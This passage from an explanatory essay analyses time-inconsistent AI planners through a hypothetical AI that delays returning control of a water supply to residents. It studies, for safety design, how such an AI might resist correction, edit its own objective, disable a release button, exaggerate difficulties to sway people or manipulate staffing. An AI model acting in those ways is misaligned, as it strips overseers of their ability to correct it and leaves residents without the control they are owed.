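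Deadlines can help even if the AI doesn't understand why it needs them. Kleinberg and Oren describe a student who must complete two projects in a three-week course. She leaves both until the last week and then drops out because the work looks like too much effort. If the teacher requires one project by the end of the second week, she finishes the course. In the handover example, suppose the AI can't hand over after a certain period. If that period is 0, 1 or 2, the AI hands over in that period, because the only alternative by then is never to do so. If it is 3 or later, the AI never hands over. A deadline therefore works only if it comes while an immediate handover still looks worthwhile to the AI.

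Another option is to penalize delay. Waiting looks only 2 points better to the AI than acting, so deducting slightly more than 2 points in any period when it delays would make it hand over at once. A deduction one period later would have to exceed 4 points, because the AI would give it half weight. O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999), in *Incentives for procrastinators*, study a harder case in which only the person doing the task knows how burdensome it will be. They find that the best available incentives usually punish delay more heavily as time passes.

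A naive AI could also learn from its own record. Hu and Zhou (2024), in *From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems*, study a planner that faces the same problem repeatedly. In each round, it assumes that it will later make the same choices it made in the previous round. They prove that in a problem with T steps, the planner's forecasts become correct after at most T − 1 rounds.

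In the handover example, the AI at first never hands over control. After one round of training, it expects never to act later, so it hands over in period 0. After two rounds, it expects to act in period 1 if it waits, so it waits, but it then hands over in period 2. After the third round, it hands over in period 0 and its forecasts are correct. A city can return control of its water supply only once, so the AI would have to do this training in simulation. Supervisors shouldn't stop training at the first good result, since the second round makes the AI's behaviour worse again.

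### Replanning when the world model is wrong

A developer might reply that an AI has to replan often because its world model will sometimes be wrong. Suppose several engineers resign in period 1 and the cost of a handover rises from 14 points to 50. Handing over then would lower human power by 10 points in total, but an AI that never reviewed its plan would still hand over. Strotz thought people seldom bind themselves because of uncertainty about their future tastes and opportunities. He considered their willingness to pay for a wider range of later choices "of overwhelming importance".

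Replanning less often would make the AI more predictable but slower to respond to changes. If it reviewed its plans only in even-numbered periods, it would hand over in period 1 as it had planned in period 0, even if the engineers had since resigned.

The AI can avoid this trade-off by updating its world model in every period while keeping the weights it had in period 0, which were 1/2 for every later period. If the cost is still 14 in period 1, it values a handover at 13 and a further delay at 8, so it hands over. If the cost has risen to 50, it values a handover at −5 and keeps control.

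## Precommitment: fixing future conduct by today's judgement

A planner that expects to change its mind can fix its later conduct by its present judgement. Strotz called this the strategy of precommitment and said it could be done either "irrevocably or by contriving a penalty for his future self". Strotz opened his paper with Odysseus, who asks to be tied up and wants the ropes tightened if he begs for release. His other examples were people who join savings clubs that pay poor interest, and his own choice to take a nine-month salary in twelve instalments. He expected people to regret such arrangements later, since a commitment nobody ever wanted to escape would have no purpose.

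If the AI in the handover example can bind itself in period 0, it commits to a handover in period 1, a plan it values at 13 points. When period 1 arrives, it values waiting 2 points more than handing over, so it would give up as much as 2 points of human power to escape the commitment. The commitment fails if the AI can escape by giving up less than that.

If every period counts equally, people get 26 points under the commitment and 36 from an immediate handover. Whether the commitment helps them depends on what the AI would otherwise do. A naive AI would never hand over, so people gain 26 points if developers impose the commitment on it. An AI that foresees its later choices knows that waiting in period 0 would lead to a handover in period 2, which it values at 8. It therefore hands over at once, which it values at 11, unless it can bind itself, in which case it waits one period and people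 lose 10 points. It would give up as many as 2 points in period 0 for the means to bind itself, and people would lose those points too.

Precommitment preserves the AI's judgement at a single date, so the choice of date matters. The table shows which plan the AI would commit to in different periods, assuming it still had control. Period −1 is one period before a handover first becomes possible.

| AI binds itself in period | Handover it fixes | Human power with equal weights |
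|---|---|---|
| −1 | Period 0 | 36 |
| 0 | Period 1 | 26 |
| 1 | Period 2 | 16 |
| 2 | Period 3 | 6 |
| 3 or later | Never | 0 |

In period −1, every period in which the AI could hand over is still in the future and has the same weight of 1/2, so the AI has no reason to delay the handover and fixes the plan that is best for people. Strotz similarly would let people bind their saving and spending if the arrangement began a couple of years later, but he worried about decisions that sacrifice the future for immediate satisfaction. Developers could follow this advice by having the AI commit before the first date on which it could act. With hyperbolic weights, the AI would still favour the nearer of two future dates, though less so with longer notice.

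### Locks, penalties and new weights

The most direct way to bind a planner is to remove its later options. The AI could give the residents' engineers a set of access codes that take effect in period 1, and delete its own means of cancelling them. Miller and Yampolskiy describe a cruder method, in which an AI reduces the intelligence, resources or information of its later self. The later self knows that its predecessor could judge better, so it follows the predecessor's instructions to avoid a bad mistake. They warn that a weakened AI may make poor decisions, and that the method fails if the later self will face too many situations for the instructions to cover. The method seems a terrible idea for an AI that runs a water supply, because the residents would depend on a system that had damaged itself on purpose.

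Penalties leave the options open but make some of them less attractive. In the handover example, a deduction of slightly more than 2 points for keeping control in period 1 would be enough. Miller and Yampolskiy give the example of someone who promises to pay a roommate $1,000 if they fail to clean their room. But an AI that cares only about human power has no money of its own to lose. A penalty that influences it must reduce human power, so the residents would lose power if the AI later broke the plan, even for a good reason. The AI could instead subtract points from its score without changing anything in the world, but in period 1 it would have a reason to delete the subtraction.

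A third method is to change the weights themselves, from time-distance weights to calendar-dated ones. Miller and Yampolskiy do this for hyperbolic weights by replacing 1/(1 + t) with

1/(1 + t + m)

where t is still the distance from the present and m is the number of periods since the change. A date t periods from now is t + m periods from the day of the change, so it keeps the weight it had on that day. If the AI in the Tuesday choice makes the change on Monday, m is 1 on Tuesday. It still gives Tuesday a weight of 1/2 and Wednesday 1/3, so it waits for the 30 points as planned.

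The same step works for any time-distance weights w(t), which become w(t + m). The weight on each date then stays fixed, so Lattimore and Hutter's condition for consistency holds with every α(k) equal to 1. In the handover example, the AI hands over willingly in period 1.

A lock or a penalty, by contrast, leaves the AI with an incentive to escape it. The AI may look for gaps in the lock or spend resources weakening it. An AI with calendar-dated weights has no such incentive, which seems a large advantage when the AI may be better at finding gaps than its developers are at closing them.

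If a restart sets the counter m back to zero on Tuesday, the weights return to 1 and 1/2 and the AI takes the 16 points. Miller and Yampolskiy discuss a version of this problem in which a copy of the AI travels close to the speed of light, experiences less time than the original and weighs trade-offs differently when it returns. Restoring an old backup could have the same effect on an ordinary computer. Developers can avoid this by storing the date of the change and calculating m from a clock that the AI doesn't control.

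### When an AI has reason to change its own objective

Developers could install calendar-dated weights themselves. But a capable AI might be able to edit its own weights, and researchers have studied when it would want to. In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that intelligent systems will tend to protect their goals, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if the system keeps pursuing it. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) turned this argument into theorems. In its model, each action both affects the world and selects the objective or decision rule that the agent will use next.

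Whether an agent that can modify itself keeps pursuing its original objective depends on how it values the future. A "hedonistic" agent judges each future period by the objective it will have at that time, so it does best by adopting an objective that gives everything the top score. A chess program of this kind that found a bug letting it rewrite its goal would stop trying to win. An "ignorant" agent uses its present objective but assumes that its present decision rule will choose all later actions. Its calculations therefore ignore the effects of changing that rule, and it could modify itself by accident. A "realistic" agent also uses its present objective, but it correctly predicts how a modified version of itself would act. Everitt and colleagues prove that if such an agent starts with the best decision rule, every rule it later adopts will also choose actions that are best by the original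 objective.

The theorem assumes that the agent discounts by the same factor in every period and knows what each modification would do. It also assumes that the agent's beliefs and scores don't depend on the modifications. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, had reached a similar result, that an agent will not choose to change its utility function or its discounting. His general framework allows many kinds of weights, but this proof uses a constant discount factor instead.

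An agent that discounts by a constant factor keeps its ranking of future plans as long as it keeps its formula. An agent with other time-distance weights must edit its formula to keep its ranking, so in that case Omohundro's argument supports self-modification. In the handover example, an AI that foresees its later choices values an immediate handover at 11 and editing its formula at 13, so it makes the edit. The theorems don't cover this case, but applying the realistic agent's method to the example gives this conclusion. The naive planner resembles the ignorant agent and has no reason to edit its formula.

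The assumption that scores don't depend on modifications is also harder to defend when the scores measure human power. In Heitzig and Potham's formula, people's capabilities today depend partly on what the robot will do later. People can therefore have different amounts of power in two situations that look the same from outside, if the robot's decision rules differ. So even with exponential weights, an AI with this objective might gain by modifying itself in ways that the theorem doesn't cover.

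Miller and Yampolskiy give several reasons why an AI might still leave inconsistent weights alone. Its developers may have blocked access to them. The AI may object to modification as such, or find that the change would damage another of its goals. It may be able to bind itself in some other way, have something more urgent to do, or lack a reliable measure of elapsed time. They also suggest that a hostile AI might wait until it was no longer under human control, to avoid revealing what it could do. That last reason is speculative, but the list means that supervisors can't conclude an AI's plans are stable just because it hasn't changed its weights.

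Delay would also change the result. In the handover example, each period the AI waits before fixing its weights postpones the handover by one period, and if it waits long enough, it fixes a plan never to hand over. Miller and Yampolskiy advise programmers to choose consistent preferences from the start, which would also let the programmers, rather than the AI, decide which date's judgement to preserve.

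### Commitments that help people plan

Heitzig and Potham expect their robot to make binding commitments for a different reason, which is that people can plan better if they know what it will do. Their Proposition 9 covers a simple case with one perfectly rational person, who thinks at first that the robot might take any action it hasn't ruled out. It also assumes that the person's possible goals don't depend on whether the robot commits itself, and that the robot always takes the action it rates highest. Under these conditions, the robot can do no better than to commit at the start to the policy that would maximise long-term power if it made no commitment. This is usually strictly better than not committing.

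The proof compares a robot that has made no commitment with the same robot after it has committed to doing what it would have done anyway, so its behaviour is identical in both cases. Knowing about the commitment can't reduce a rational person's chance of attaining any goal, and often increases it. The person's power rises with these chances, and long-term power rises with the person's power.

Suppose a resident can train for a handover in period 1 or period 2, but not both, and the AI will hand over in period 1. If she thinks period 2 is more likely, she trains for the wrong date and can't help run the system when she needs to. A binding announcement of the date prevents this mistake without changing what the AI does.

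The argument assumes that, even without a commitment, the robot would follow the policy that is best at the start. This assumption is false for an inconsistent planner such as the AI in the handover example. Committing such an AI to the best plan changes what it does, which can help or harm people apart from any benefit to their planning. The assumption can also fail with exponential weights if ρ differs from 1, as it did for the AI that planned a gamble for five people and then rejected it.

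Proposition 9 still gives an inconsistent AI a reason to make a binding announcement of whatever it will actually do, but it doesn't determine which date's plan the AI should commit to.

In an extension of the same model, Heitzig and Potham let the person choose the commitment. The robot labels several buttons with policies, and the person presses one to bind the robot to that policy. They analyse this for a robot that cares mainly about the person's immediate power, but the idea would suit the handover too. If one button set the handover for period 0 and another for period 1, residents who gave all periods equal weight would press the first and receive the full 36 points. The AI would still decide what to put on the buttons, so developers would need to make sure it offered an early date.

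### Binding before the facts are in

The three methods differ in how much they lose when a plan turns out badly. Suppose again that several engineers may resign before period 1, in which case any later handover would lose 50 points instead of 14. The AI learns in period 1 whether they have resigned. The middle columns of the table give total human power with all periods weighted equally. If the chance of resignations is above the figure in the last column, the AI, judging in period 0, would hand over at once instead of committing to a handover in period 1.

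| Method | Cost stays at 14 | Cost rises to 50 | Chance at which the AI stops waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later options removed | 26 | −10 | 11% |
| Penalty of 3 points | 26 | −3 | 14% |
| Calendar-dated weights | 26 | 0 | 15% |

With its options removed, the AI has to go through with a harmful handover. With a penalty, it keeps control, but people lose the 3 points. With calendar-dated weights, it keeps control without further loss, because the weights fix how it judges plans, not which plan it follows. That flexibility makes them the best of the three here, although they depend on the AI recognising the change and reporting it honestly.

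The thresholds are low because waiting had only a small advantage. In period 0, the AI values a guaranteed handover in period 1 at 13 and an immediate one at 11. If it has removed its options and resignations then raise the cost, the 13 becomes −5. If the chance of resignations is q, waiting is worth 13 − 18q, which is below 11 once q exceeds one in nine.

A more careful lock could contain conditions, such as requiring a handover in period 1 unless more than three engineers have resigned. That would avoid the loss in this case, but it wouldn't cover events that nobody thought of in period 0, and there would be many of those over several decades. The AI could also exploit the conditions. If it wants to avoid the handover in period 1 and has some influence over staffing, it could drive away enough engineers to meet the condition.

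### Keeping human correction possible

A commitment that holds against the AI's later judgement may also hold against the people it serves. If the AI has deleted its means of cancelling the handover, it can't wait when residents find that they aren't ready. Changing the weights doesn't remove this danger. Suppose the developers want to give the AI exponential weights with d = 0.5 from period 1 on, which would lead it never to hand over. If the AI has fixed its period 0 weights and foresees the change, it expects to lose a plan worth 13 points, so it has a reason to stop the developers.

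Everitt and colleagues acknowledge the same drawback in their realistic agents, which resist designers who try to correct a faulty objective. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) illustrates it in a gridworld where an agent should collect diamonds but starts with a reward function that favours rocks. A user will correct the function if the agent passes by. The paper compares two agents that both judge the future by their present reward function. One predicts that a new function would change its later actions, so it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. The other plans as if it would always choose by its present function, so it has no reason to avoid the user, receives the correction and collects diamonds.

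This result is awkward for precommitment because an AI must foresee its later choices to see any need to bind itself, and the same foresight gives it a reason to avoid correction. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* concludes that the choice between the two agents depends on whether protecting the objective from accidents matters more than letting the user change it.

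A developer may be able to separate the two kinds of change. The AI could foresee and correct for drift in its own weights, but plan as if people would never alter its objective. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* proposes something similar for agents that learn what people want. These agents plan for what they may learn but ignore the possibility that people will change the learning process, so they don't try to prevent such changes. But an AI designed this way can't prepare for corrections, even obvious ones. For example, it might sign a ten-year contract the day before its developers were due to change its task.

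The supporting proof also assumes that the objective has no direct effect on the world. This assumption is doubtful for an AI that manages human power, because residents who know its weights will plan around them. The AI could then have a reason to influence its own future weights just because of how people would respond.

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) takes another approach, in which an agent protects its reward function from drift but accepts a switch to a different one. The method adds a correction to the agent's score, equal to the difference between the values the agent expects under the two functions. In the handover example, if the developers' change would lower the AI's score by 13 points, a correction of 13 would leave it with nothing to gain by resisting. The proof holds only in worlds that satisfy a special constraint, and it applies to a version of the method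 that fixes a "self-sabotage" problem in a simpler one. The method is promising, but a small error in the correction would give the AI a reason either to prevent the switch or to cause it.

#### A right of release

People could also keep the power to release the AI from its commitment. The lock would then bind the AI but not them. Heitzig and Potham's objective gives the AI some reason to accept this, because the ability to cancel a plan is itself a form of power. In their model of a robot with a pause button, a working button adds one bit to the person's power. If people already have a lot of power, the robot leaves the button working roughly when

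p × γᵣ × d < 1

where p is the chance per period that the person pauses the robot and d is the number of bits the person loses while it is paused. If the same reasoning applies to a right of release, the AI will tolerate one that people rarely use or that does little harm. It will try to remove one that it expects them to use often and at a high cost. But the AI may be wrong about the cost, and people need the right most when it is. Developers should therefore put the release mechanism where the AI can't disable it, whatever its objective recommends.

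A right of release also weakens the commitment. Suppose the AI expects people to release it in period 1 with probability p, after which it would go back to its old weights and hand over in period 2. In period 0 it values the commitment at

13 × (1 − p) + 8 × p = 13 − 5p

If p is above 0.4, this is less than the 11 points it assigns to handing over at once, so it does that instead. The weaker commitment happens to be better for people here, but it would be worse for them in a case where waiting was worthwhile.

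Under a lock or a penalty, the AI also has a motive to influence people's decision about whether to release it. In period 1 it would gain 2 points by its own measure if they did, so it might exaggerate the difficulties of the handover. Heitzig and Potham expect that their robot might give people false beliefs about one another if that increased measured power. Calendar-dated weights remove the motive to influence the decision, since the AI still wants to hand over in period 1. This also makes them safer, as long as people can still change the weights.

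The residents may also have inconsistent weights. They lose services during the handover, and if they weight the present as the AI originally did, they will prefer to wait when period 1 arrives. They would then release the AI from its commitment and keep postponing the handover. Requiring one period's notice for a release would prevent this, because residents deciding in period 0 would still prefer a handover in period 1 to one in period 2 and would leave the commitment in place.

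A notice period is too slow for emergencies, so people would also need a way to stop the handover immediately. They could reserve it for cases where outside engineers confirm that the handover would be dangerous, which would make it harder for the AI to talk people out of the handover. Asking people to confirm the order would also catch some mistakes. In one of Heitzig and Potham's examples, a person gives the wrong order 10 percent of the time and slightly discounts delayed success, and the robot does best by asking for confirmation once before it acts.

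## Sophisticated planning: choosing the best plan that will be followed

A planner that can't commit to its future choices can still predict them. It can then follow the strategy Strotz called consistent planning, which is to reject every plan it won't carry out and choose the best of the rest. Economists call a planner that does this sophisticated. In period 0 of the handover example, the AI ranks the plan to wait one period highest, at 13 points. But it will drop that plan in period 1, so an AI that foresees this has to choose a different one.

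### From Strotz's formula to a game

Strotz solved the problem for a consumer who can reconsider at every instant. He concluded that this consumer acts on exponential weights, which fall at the rate his true weights are falling at the present moment, and that the later shape of his true weights has no effect. Hyperbolic weights, 1/(1 + t), start with a slope of −1, so the consumer acts on e^(−t) instead, and each period counts for about 37 percent of the one before. An AI with the same hyperbolic weights would give a date ten periods away a weight of 1/11 but act as if the weight were about 0.00005.

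Strotz's calculation is incomplete because, at each instant, his consumer only spreads a fixed amount over the next short interval. He never considers whether to leave more for later, or how his later self would spend it. Tyson (2007), in *Management of a Capital Stock by Strotz’s Naive Planner*, recounts that Robert Pollak found the analysis defective in 1968, and that Peleg and Yaari (1973) and Goldman (1980) continued correcting it.

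The corrected theory treats the planner at each date as a separate player in a game. Each player chooses one action, evaluates the whole future using the weights it holds at its own date, and knows how later players will respond. Strotz had already described a similar situation, in which the eldest of several brothers divides the income of a family estate each year, knowing that he will die next and another brother will take over. He might give extra now to the brothers his successor will neglect. In 1968, Phelps and Pollak applied the same reasoning to successive generations, each able to save for the next but unable to control how the next uses the savings.

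The solution is a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Lattimore and Hutter define it as a policy that passes the following test at every date t and after every possible history:

value at date t of following the policy ≥ value at date t of taking any other action now and following the policy afterwards

Both values use the weights of date t. The test also covers histories that will never occur, so the AI can't base today's choice on a promise or threat that it would not later carry out.

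### Working backwards through the handover

If there is a last period, the AI can find the equilibrium by backward induction. It works out what it would do in the last period, then what it would do in the period before, given that answer, and so on back to the present. The table shows this calculation for the handover example. The third column gives the value of waiting, given the choices the AI would make later.

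| Period | Hand over now | Wait | What happens after waiting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −14 | **0** | No handover | Keep control |
| 4 | −9 | **0** | No handover | Keep control |
| 3 | −4 | **0** | No handover | Keep control |
| 2 | **1** | 0 | No handover | Hand over |
| 1 | 6 | **8** | Handover in period 2 | Wait |
| 0 | **11** | 8 | Handover in period 2 | Hand over |

The AI hands over in period 0 because it knows that in period 1 it would wait again, and a delay of two periods is worse than none. People gain the full 36 points, compared with 26 under precommitment in period 0 and nothing under naive replanning.

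The result depends on how much time is left. To this AI, a delay of one period always looks 2 points better than handing over now, and a delay of two periods looks 3 points worse. The AI would therefore hand over in the last period in which a handover is worthwhile, wait in the period before that, and so on, alternating back to the start. If the system lasted for seven periods instead of six, the AI would wait once and hand over in period 1. If it lasted for 1,000 periods, the AI would hand over at once, and people would gain the 9,976 points that a naive AI would have lost. The AI still wants to postpone, but in this example foresight limits the delay to one period.

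Alternation means that a deadline can delay the handover. Suppose the AI can't hand over after period 1. It would then hand over in period 1, because the only alternative is never to do so. Knowing this in period 0, it waits, and people gain 26 points instead of 36. The same deadline would help people if the AI were naive, since a naive AI would otherwise never hand over. A supervisor who doesn't know whether the AI is naive or sophisticated can't tell whether this deadline will speed up the handover or delay it.

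### How badly a sophisticated planner can do

Kleinberg and colleagues prove a limit on the extra cost for tasks that the planner must finish at the lowest cost. If a sophisticated planner gives later costs a weight of b, its total cost is at most 1/b times the lowest possible total. With b = 1/2, the total is at most double the minimum, however many steps the task has, so the planner avoids the exponential losses of a naive planner.

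The proof also works backwards. Let x be the cost of the next step and S the true cost of everything after it, given what the planner will later do. The planner chooses the step with the smallest x + bS. Suppose the limit holds for all later stages, so that S is at most 1/b times the lowest cost of finishing from there. For the first step of the lowest-cost route, bS is then at most the lowest cost of the remainder, so x + bS is at most the lowest total cost. The chosen step's x + bS is no larger, so it is also at most the lowest total cost. Since x + S can't exceed (x + bS)/b, the limit holds at this stage too.

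The project from the discussion of naive planning costs 1 to finish today and 90 percent more after each delay. With b = 1/2 and ten possible delays, a naive planner finishes at a cost of 613, while a sophisticated planner finishes immediately at a cost of 1. With eleven possible delays, the sophisticated planner waits once and finishes at a cost of 1.9, close to the limit of 2.

A sophisticated planner can still do worse than a naive one on a particular task. In a numerical version of an example by Kleinberg and colleagues, the first route to a handover takes 10 units of effort now, after which the AI can finish for 1 unit or put off the last step and finish for 1.9. The second route takes no effort now and 21.8 units later. With b = 1/2, a naive AI compares 10.5 with 10.9 and takes the first route. It then puts off the last step and uses 11.9 units in total. A sophisticated AI foresees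 that delay, so it compares 10.95 with 10.9 and takes the second route, which uses 21.8. It uses 9.9 more units than the naive AI to avoid wasting 0.9, because all of the second route's effort comes later and so gets half weight.

Larger benefits can also discourage a sophisticated planner from starting a project. In another of their examples, the first stage costs 3, and the planner can then finish for 3 or wait and finish for 5. With b = 1/2, it completes the project if the reward is 9 or 11, but doesn't start if the reward is 10 (assuming that it goes ahead when costs and benefits are equal). At 9, the planner knows that it would never pay the late cost of 5, so it will finish on time. At 10, it would pay that cost, so it expects to finish late, which makes the project no longer worthwhile. At 11, the reward is large enough to justify starting even though it will finish late. However,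 a sophisticated planner never abandons a project halfway, as a naive one sometimes does, because it can tell in advance whether it will finish.

A sophisticated planner loses the most in tasks where it only collects rewards. The AI in the earlier example can release a reserve once in any of four periods, for a gain of 3, 5, 8 or 13 points. In the third period it would take the 8, since it values the later 13 at half, or 6.5. Because it predicts this, in the second period it would take the 5 instead of waiting for the 8, which it values at 4. In the first period it therefore takes the 3 instead of waiting for the 5, which it values at 2.5, while the naive AI ends up with 8.

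Longer waits widen the gap. If a reserve is worth 1 point at first and grows by 90 percent in each of ten further periods, a naive AI with b = 1/2 collects 323 of the possible 613 points. A sophisticated one collects only 1, because it foresees that each later self would spend the reserve too early, and so spends it immediately. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a sophisticated planner's share of the best total can shrink exponentially with the length of the task, while a naive planner always gets at least a share b. For an AI that should build up human power slowly, such as by saving for a crisis, spending the reserve immediately seems a more serious failure than procrastination.

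Removing options can fix this. If the AI can't release the four-period reserve in the third period, it compares 5 with 6.5 in the second period and waits. In the first period it compares 3 with 6.5 and also waits, so people get all 13 points. Kleinberg and colleagues prove a general version for tasks drawn as a graph, with n points for stages and arrows for possible steps. For any small fraction ε, deleting at most that fraction of the arrows is enough to raise the planner's share to the order of n^(−ε/2). This share still falls as the task gets longer, but far more slowly than it does without the deletions.

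Foresight can also affect how much risk a planner takes. *Periodic portfolio selection with quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (Hamaguchi and Tse, 2024) models a fund manager whose clients review performance at regular intervals. The manager gambles to avoid losses but plays safe with gains. In this model, a sophisticated manager may borrow too much to invest when performance is poor and invest too little when it is good. This manager takes on more risk of rare, large losses than a naive one. The result depends on the manager's unusual attitude to gains and losses, which differs from the one in Heitzig and Potham's objective, but it shows that making a planner sophisticated doesn't necessarily make it cautious.

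### Futures without a last period

Backward induction needs a last period to start from. Lattimore and Hutter prove that an equilibrium also exists without one, for any set of weights that makes rewards in the far future negligible, provided that the planner has finitely many actions and observations. To prove this, they cut the future off after some date, find an equilibrium by backward induction, and then move the cut-off later and later. Some sequence of these solutions converges to a policy that is an equilibrium for the endless future.

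There may be more than one equilibrium. Suppose the water system in the handover example lasts forever, and the AI also discounts by a factor of 0.99 per period, which keeps the totals finite. It then values handing over now at 481.0, in the next period at 483.1, and in two periods at 478.3. In one equilibrium the AI hands over in any even-numbered period, and in another it hands over in any odd-numbered period. In both, the AI waits if it would hand over in the next period, and hands over now if it would otherwise wait two periods. If the problem is cut off after a finite number of periods, the result matches one equilibrium or the other, depending on whether that number is odd or even.

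Lattimore and Hutter find the same pattern in an agent that values only rewards at the current step and the next, and can collect a reward once. The reward grows from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 and so on as the agent waits. A naive agent waits forever and gets nothing. The only two equilibria are collecting at odd steps and collecting at even steps.

Lattimore and Hutter suggest that the agent at the first date can choose between the two equilibria because it moves first. It would choose the one in which it waits and its next self collects 2/3. But the next self could use the same reasoning to switch to the other equilibrium and wait, and the endless procrastination would return. The agent therefore needs some reason to stay with the equilibrium it first chose. Lattimore and Hutter say that how players would choose an equilibrium is surprisingly understudied, and they see this as one more reason to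 give agents consistent weights.

In a third solution to the endless handover example, the AI hands over with a probability of about 69 percent in every period, so it doesn't need to keep track of odd and even periods. Waiting then leads to a random delay with an average value of exactly 481, so the AI is indifferent between acting and waiting. The expected delay is less than half a period. However, people would not know the date in advance, which is a drawback if they have to prepare.

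### Is there a committed planner that acts the same way?

Strotz thought that a sophisticated planner acts like an ordinary one with different weights. His formula was wrong in general, but the idea holds in some models. Mbodji and Pirvu (2024), in *Portfolio Time Consistency and Utility Weighted Discount Rates*, study an investor with non-exponential weights who divides money between a stock, savings and spending. They derive a new discount rate by averaging the investor's true rates, giving more influence to the dates and outcomes that contribute most to the total value. When this rate replaces the true rates, the equilibrium solves the same equation as an ordinary, consistent investor's problem.

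The new rate depends on what the investor will do, which in turn depends on the rate. Mbodji and Pirvu therefore start with a guessed rate, work out the best strategy for it, calculate the average rate that strategy implies, and repeat until the rate stops changing. With exponential weights, the result is the original rate.

The substitute rate depends on the situation as well as the planner. In the handover example, the AI hands over in period 0 when there is no deadline, but waits when the deadline is period 1. A planner with a fixed set of weights would not do this, because if an immediate handover is the best of all the available plans, it is still the best when a deadline rules out some of the others. Lattimore and Hutter use a similar example to prove that, for some sophisticated planners, no set of weights would lead an ordinary planner to make the same choices. An outsider who estimates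 a sophisticated AI's weights from its behavior in one setting may therefore predict its behavior badly in another.

### Learning an equilibrium

Standard reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves its policy by trial and error, can't be applied directly to inconsistent planners. Lesmana and Pun (2021), in *A Subgame Perfect Equilibrium Reinforcement Learning Approach to Time-inconsistent Problems*, identify two obstacles. The value of a policy today doesn't follow from its value tomorrow, because the weights change between the two days. And a change that improves the policy by tomorrow's weights may make it worse by today's, so the usual proof that each revision improves the policy fails.

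Their method, backward policy iteration, works as follows for a task with a fixed last date.

1. Start with any policy, which gives an action for every date and state.
2. Go to the last date. For each state, calculate the value of every action by that date's weights.
3. If some action is strictly better than the one in the policy, switch to it. Otherwise change nothing, even if another action is equally good.
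4. Move one date back and do the same, assuming that the planner will follow the revised policy from the next date on.
5. After reaching the first date, start again from the last one. Stop when a complete pass changes nothing.

The program stores how the planner at each date would value each later reward, because one number per reward is no longer enough.

Suppose the AI in the handover example starts with the policy of never handing over. The first pass works backward from period 5 to period 0 and changes only periods 2 and 0 to handovers. The second pass changes nothing, so the method stops at the equilibrium in the table.

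Lesmana and Pun prove that, with finitely many states and actions, the method always stops at an equilibrium policy. They measure progress at the latest date at which two successive policies differ in value. The new policy is always better there, by that date's own weights, so the method never returns to an earlier policy. If the planner always switches to the best available action, one pass is enough and a second only confirms the result. Hu and Zhou's repeated planner instead revises all its choices at once, which is why its behaviour in the handover example gets worse before it gets better.

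Large problems have too many states for this, so Lesmana and Pun also derive versions that learn from simulated experience, and they test these on an investment problem. They criticize some earlier learning agents with hyperbolic weights because nobody had shown in what sense the learned policies are optimal. Such an agent can perform well without being naive, precommitted or sophisticated in any exact sense.

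More recent work studies planners whose choices are slightly random. *Entropy regularization* softens a planner's choices by rewarding it for keeping them random, so that better actions become more likely but not certain. *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization* (2026) studies the existence of equilibria and policy iteration for such planners (MDPs, or Markov decision processes, are a standard model of step-by-step decisions). It cites separate work on decision processes with quasi-hyperbolic weights, and on proving that equilibria exist by softening the choices and then reducing the softening towards zero. Softening helps because the probabilities change smoothly with the values of the actions, whereas a hard choice can jump from one action to another. In the endless handover example, an AI that uses the same softened rule in every period approaches the 69 percent solution as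 the softening is reduced to zero.

### Heitzig and Potham's rule as a softened equilibrium

Heitzig and Potham don't present their robot as a player in a game against its later selves, but their equations have the same structure. The robot chooses action a in a given state with a probability proportional to

2^(βᵣQ(a))

where Q(a) measures the long-term human power that the robot expects after the action. That expectation takes in the robot's own later behaviour, including its random choices. The model has finitely many states and never returns to an earlier one, so a program can start from the final states and work backwards. At each state, the later policy is already known when the program calculates the present choice. This is backward induction with a softened choice in place of a strict one.

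With exponential weights and ρ = 1, the robot ranks plans the same way at every date, and Lattimore and Hutter's results imply that the equilibrium is also the best plan, apart from the softness in the robot's choices. The game between the robot's selves at different dates matters if a developer changes the weights or chooses another ρ. The same equations would then produce a softened version of sophisticated planning, even though nobody had programmed the robot to predict that it would depart from its own plans.

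Under this rule with βᵣ = 1, the AI in the handover example hands over with a probability of about 64 percent in each of periods 0, 1 and 2 if it still has control, and rarely afterwards. It no longer strictly alternates between acting and waiting. In period 1, for instance, waiting is less attractive than before because the AI can no longer be sure that it would act in period 2. People regain control by period 2 with a probability of 95 percent and gain about 30 points on average, compared with 36 under the strict rule. As βᵣ grows, the probabilities return to the strict pattern of acting, waiting and acting.

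### Present power depends on later conduct

People's power today depends partly on what the AI will do later, so a naive AI that mistakes its plan for a forecast can overstate that power. Suppose a resident can reach a goal in period 2 only if the AI hands over control in period 1, which the AI plans to do but won't. With γₕ = 0.9, the naive AI in period 0 calculates the resident's capability for that goal as 0.9² = 0.81, when the true value is 0. If the resident's only other possible goal already holds, and ζ = 2, the resident has no real choice, and the AI overstates the resident's present power by log₂(1 + 0.81²) = 0.73 bits.

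Backward induction prevents the error because the program works out the later policy before it calculates anyone's capability. If the softened AI with βᵣ = 1 has waited in period 0, it will hand over in period 1 with 64 percent probability, so the capability is 0.64 × 0.81 = 0.52. The formula therefore counts people's power only to the extent that they can rely on the AI to hand over.

An accurate forecast can also encourage delay. Suppose a handover due in the next period already adds 7 points to human power, because people can start projects that they will finish once they have control. The strict AI now values waiting in period 1 at 8 + 7 = 15. In period 0, waiting is worth 8 plus half of 7, or 11.5, compared with 11 for handing over. Because the AI gets credit for a handover before making one, it waits until period 2, and people gain 23 points instead of 36. Developers who use such a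 measure should check whether anticipated power gives the AI a reason to delay.

Lattimore and Hutter's existence theorem doesn't directly cover objectives based on future human power, since it assumes that rewards depend only on what has happened so far. This gap doesn't matter in Heitzig and Potham's finite model, because the softened rule gives exactly one set of probabilities for each state. If the world can return to an earlier state, however, today's power depends on a policy that itself depends on today's power, and there may be several consistent solutions. Heitzig and Potham compare this circularity to "performative" learning problems, in which an agent's policy changes the rewards it is trying to maximise.

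### What supervisors can rely on

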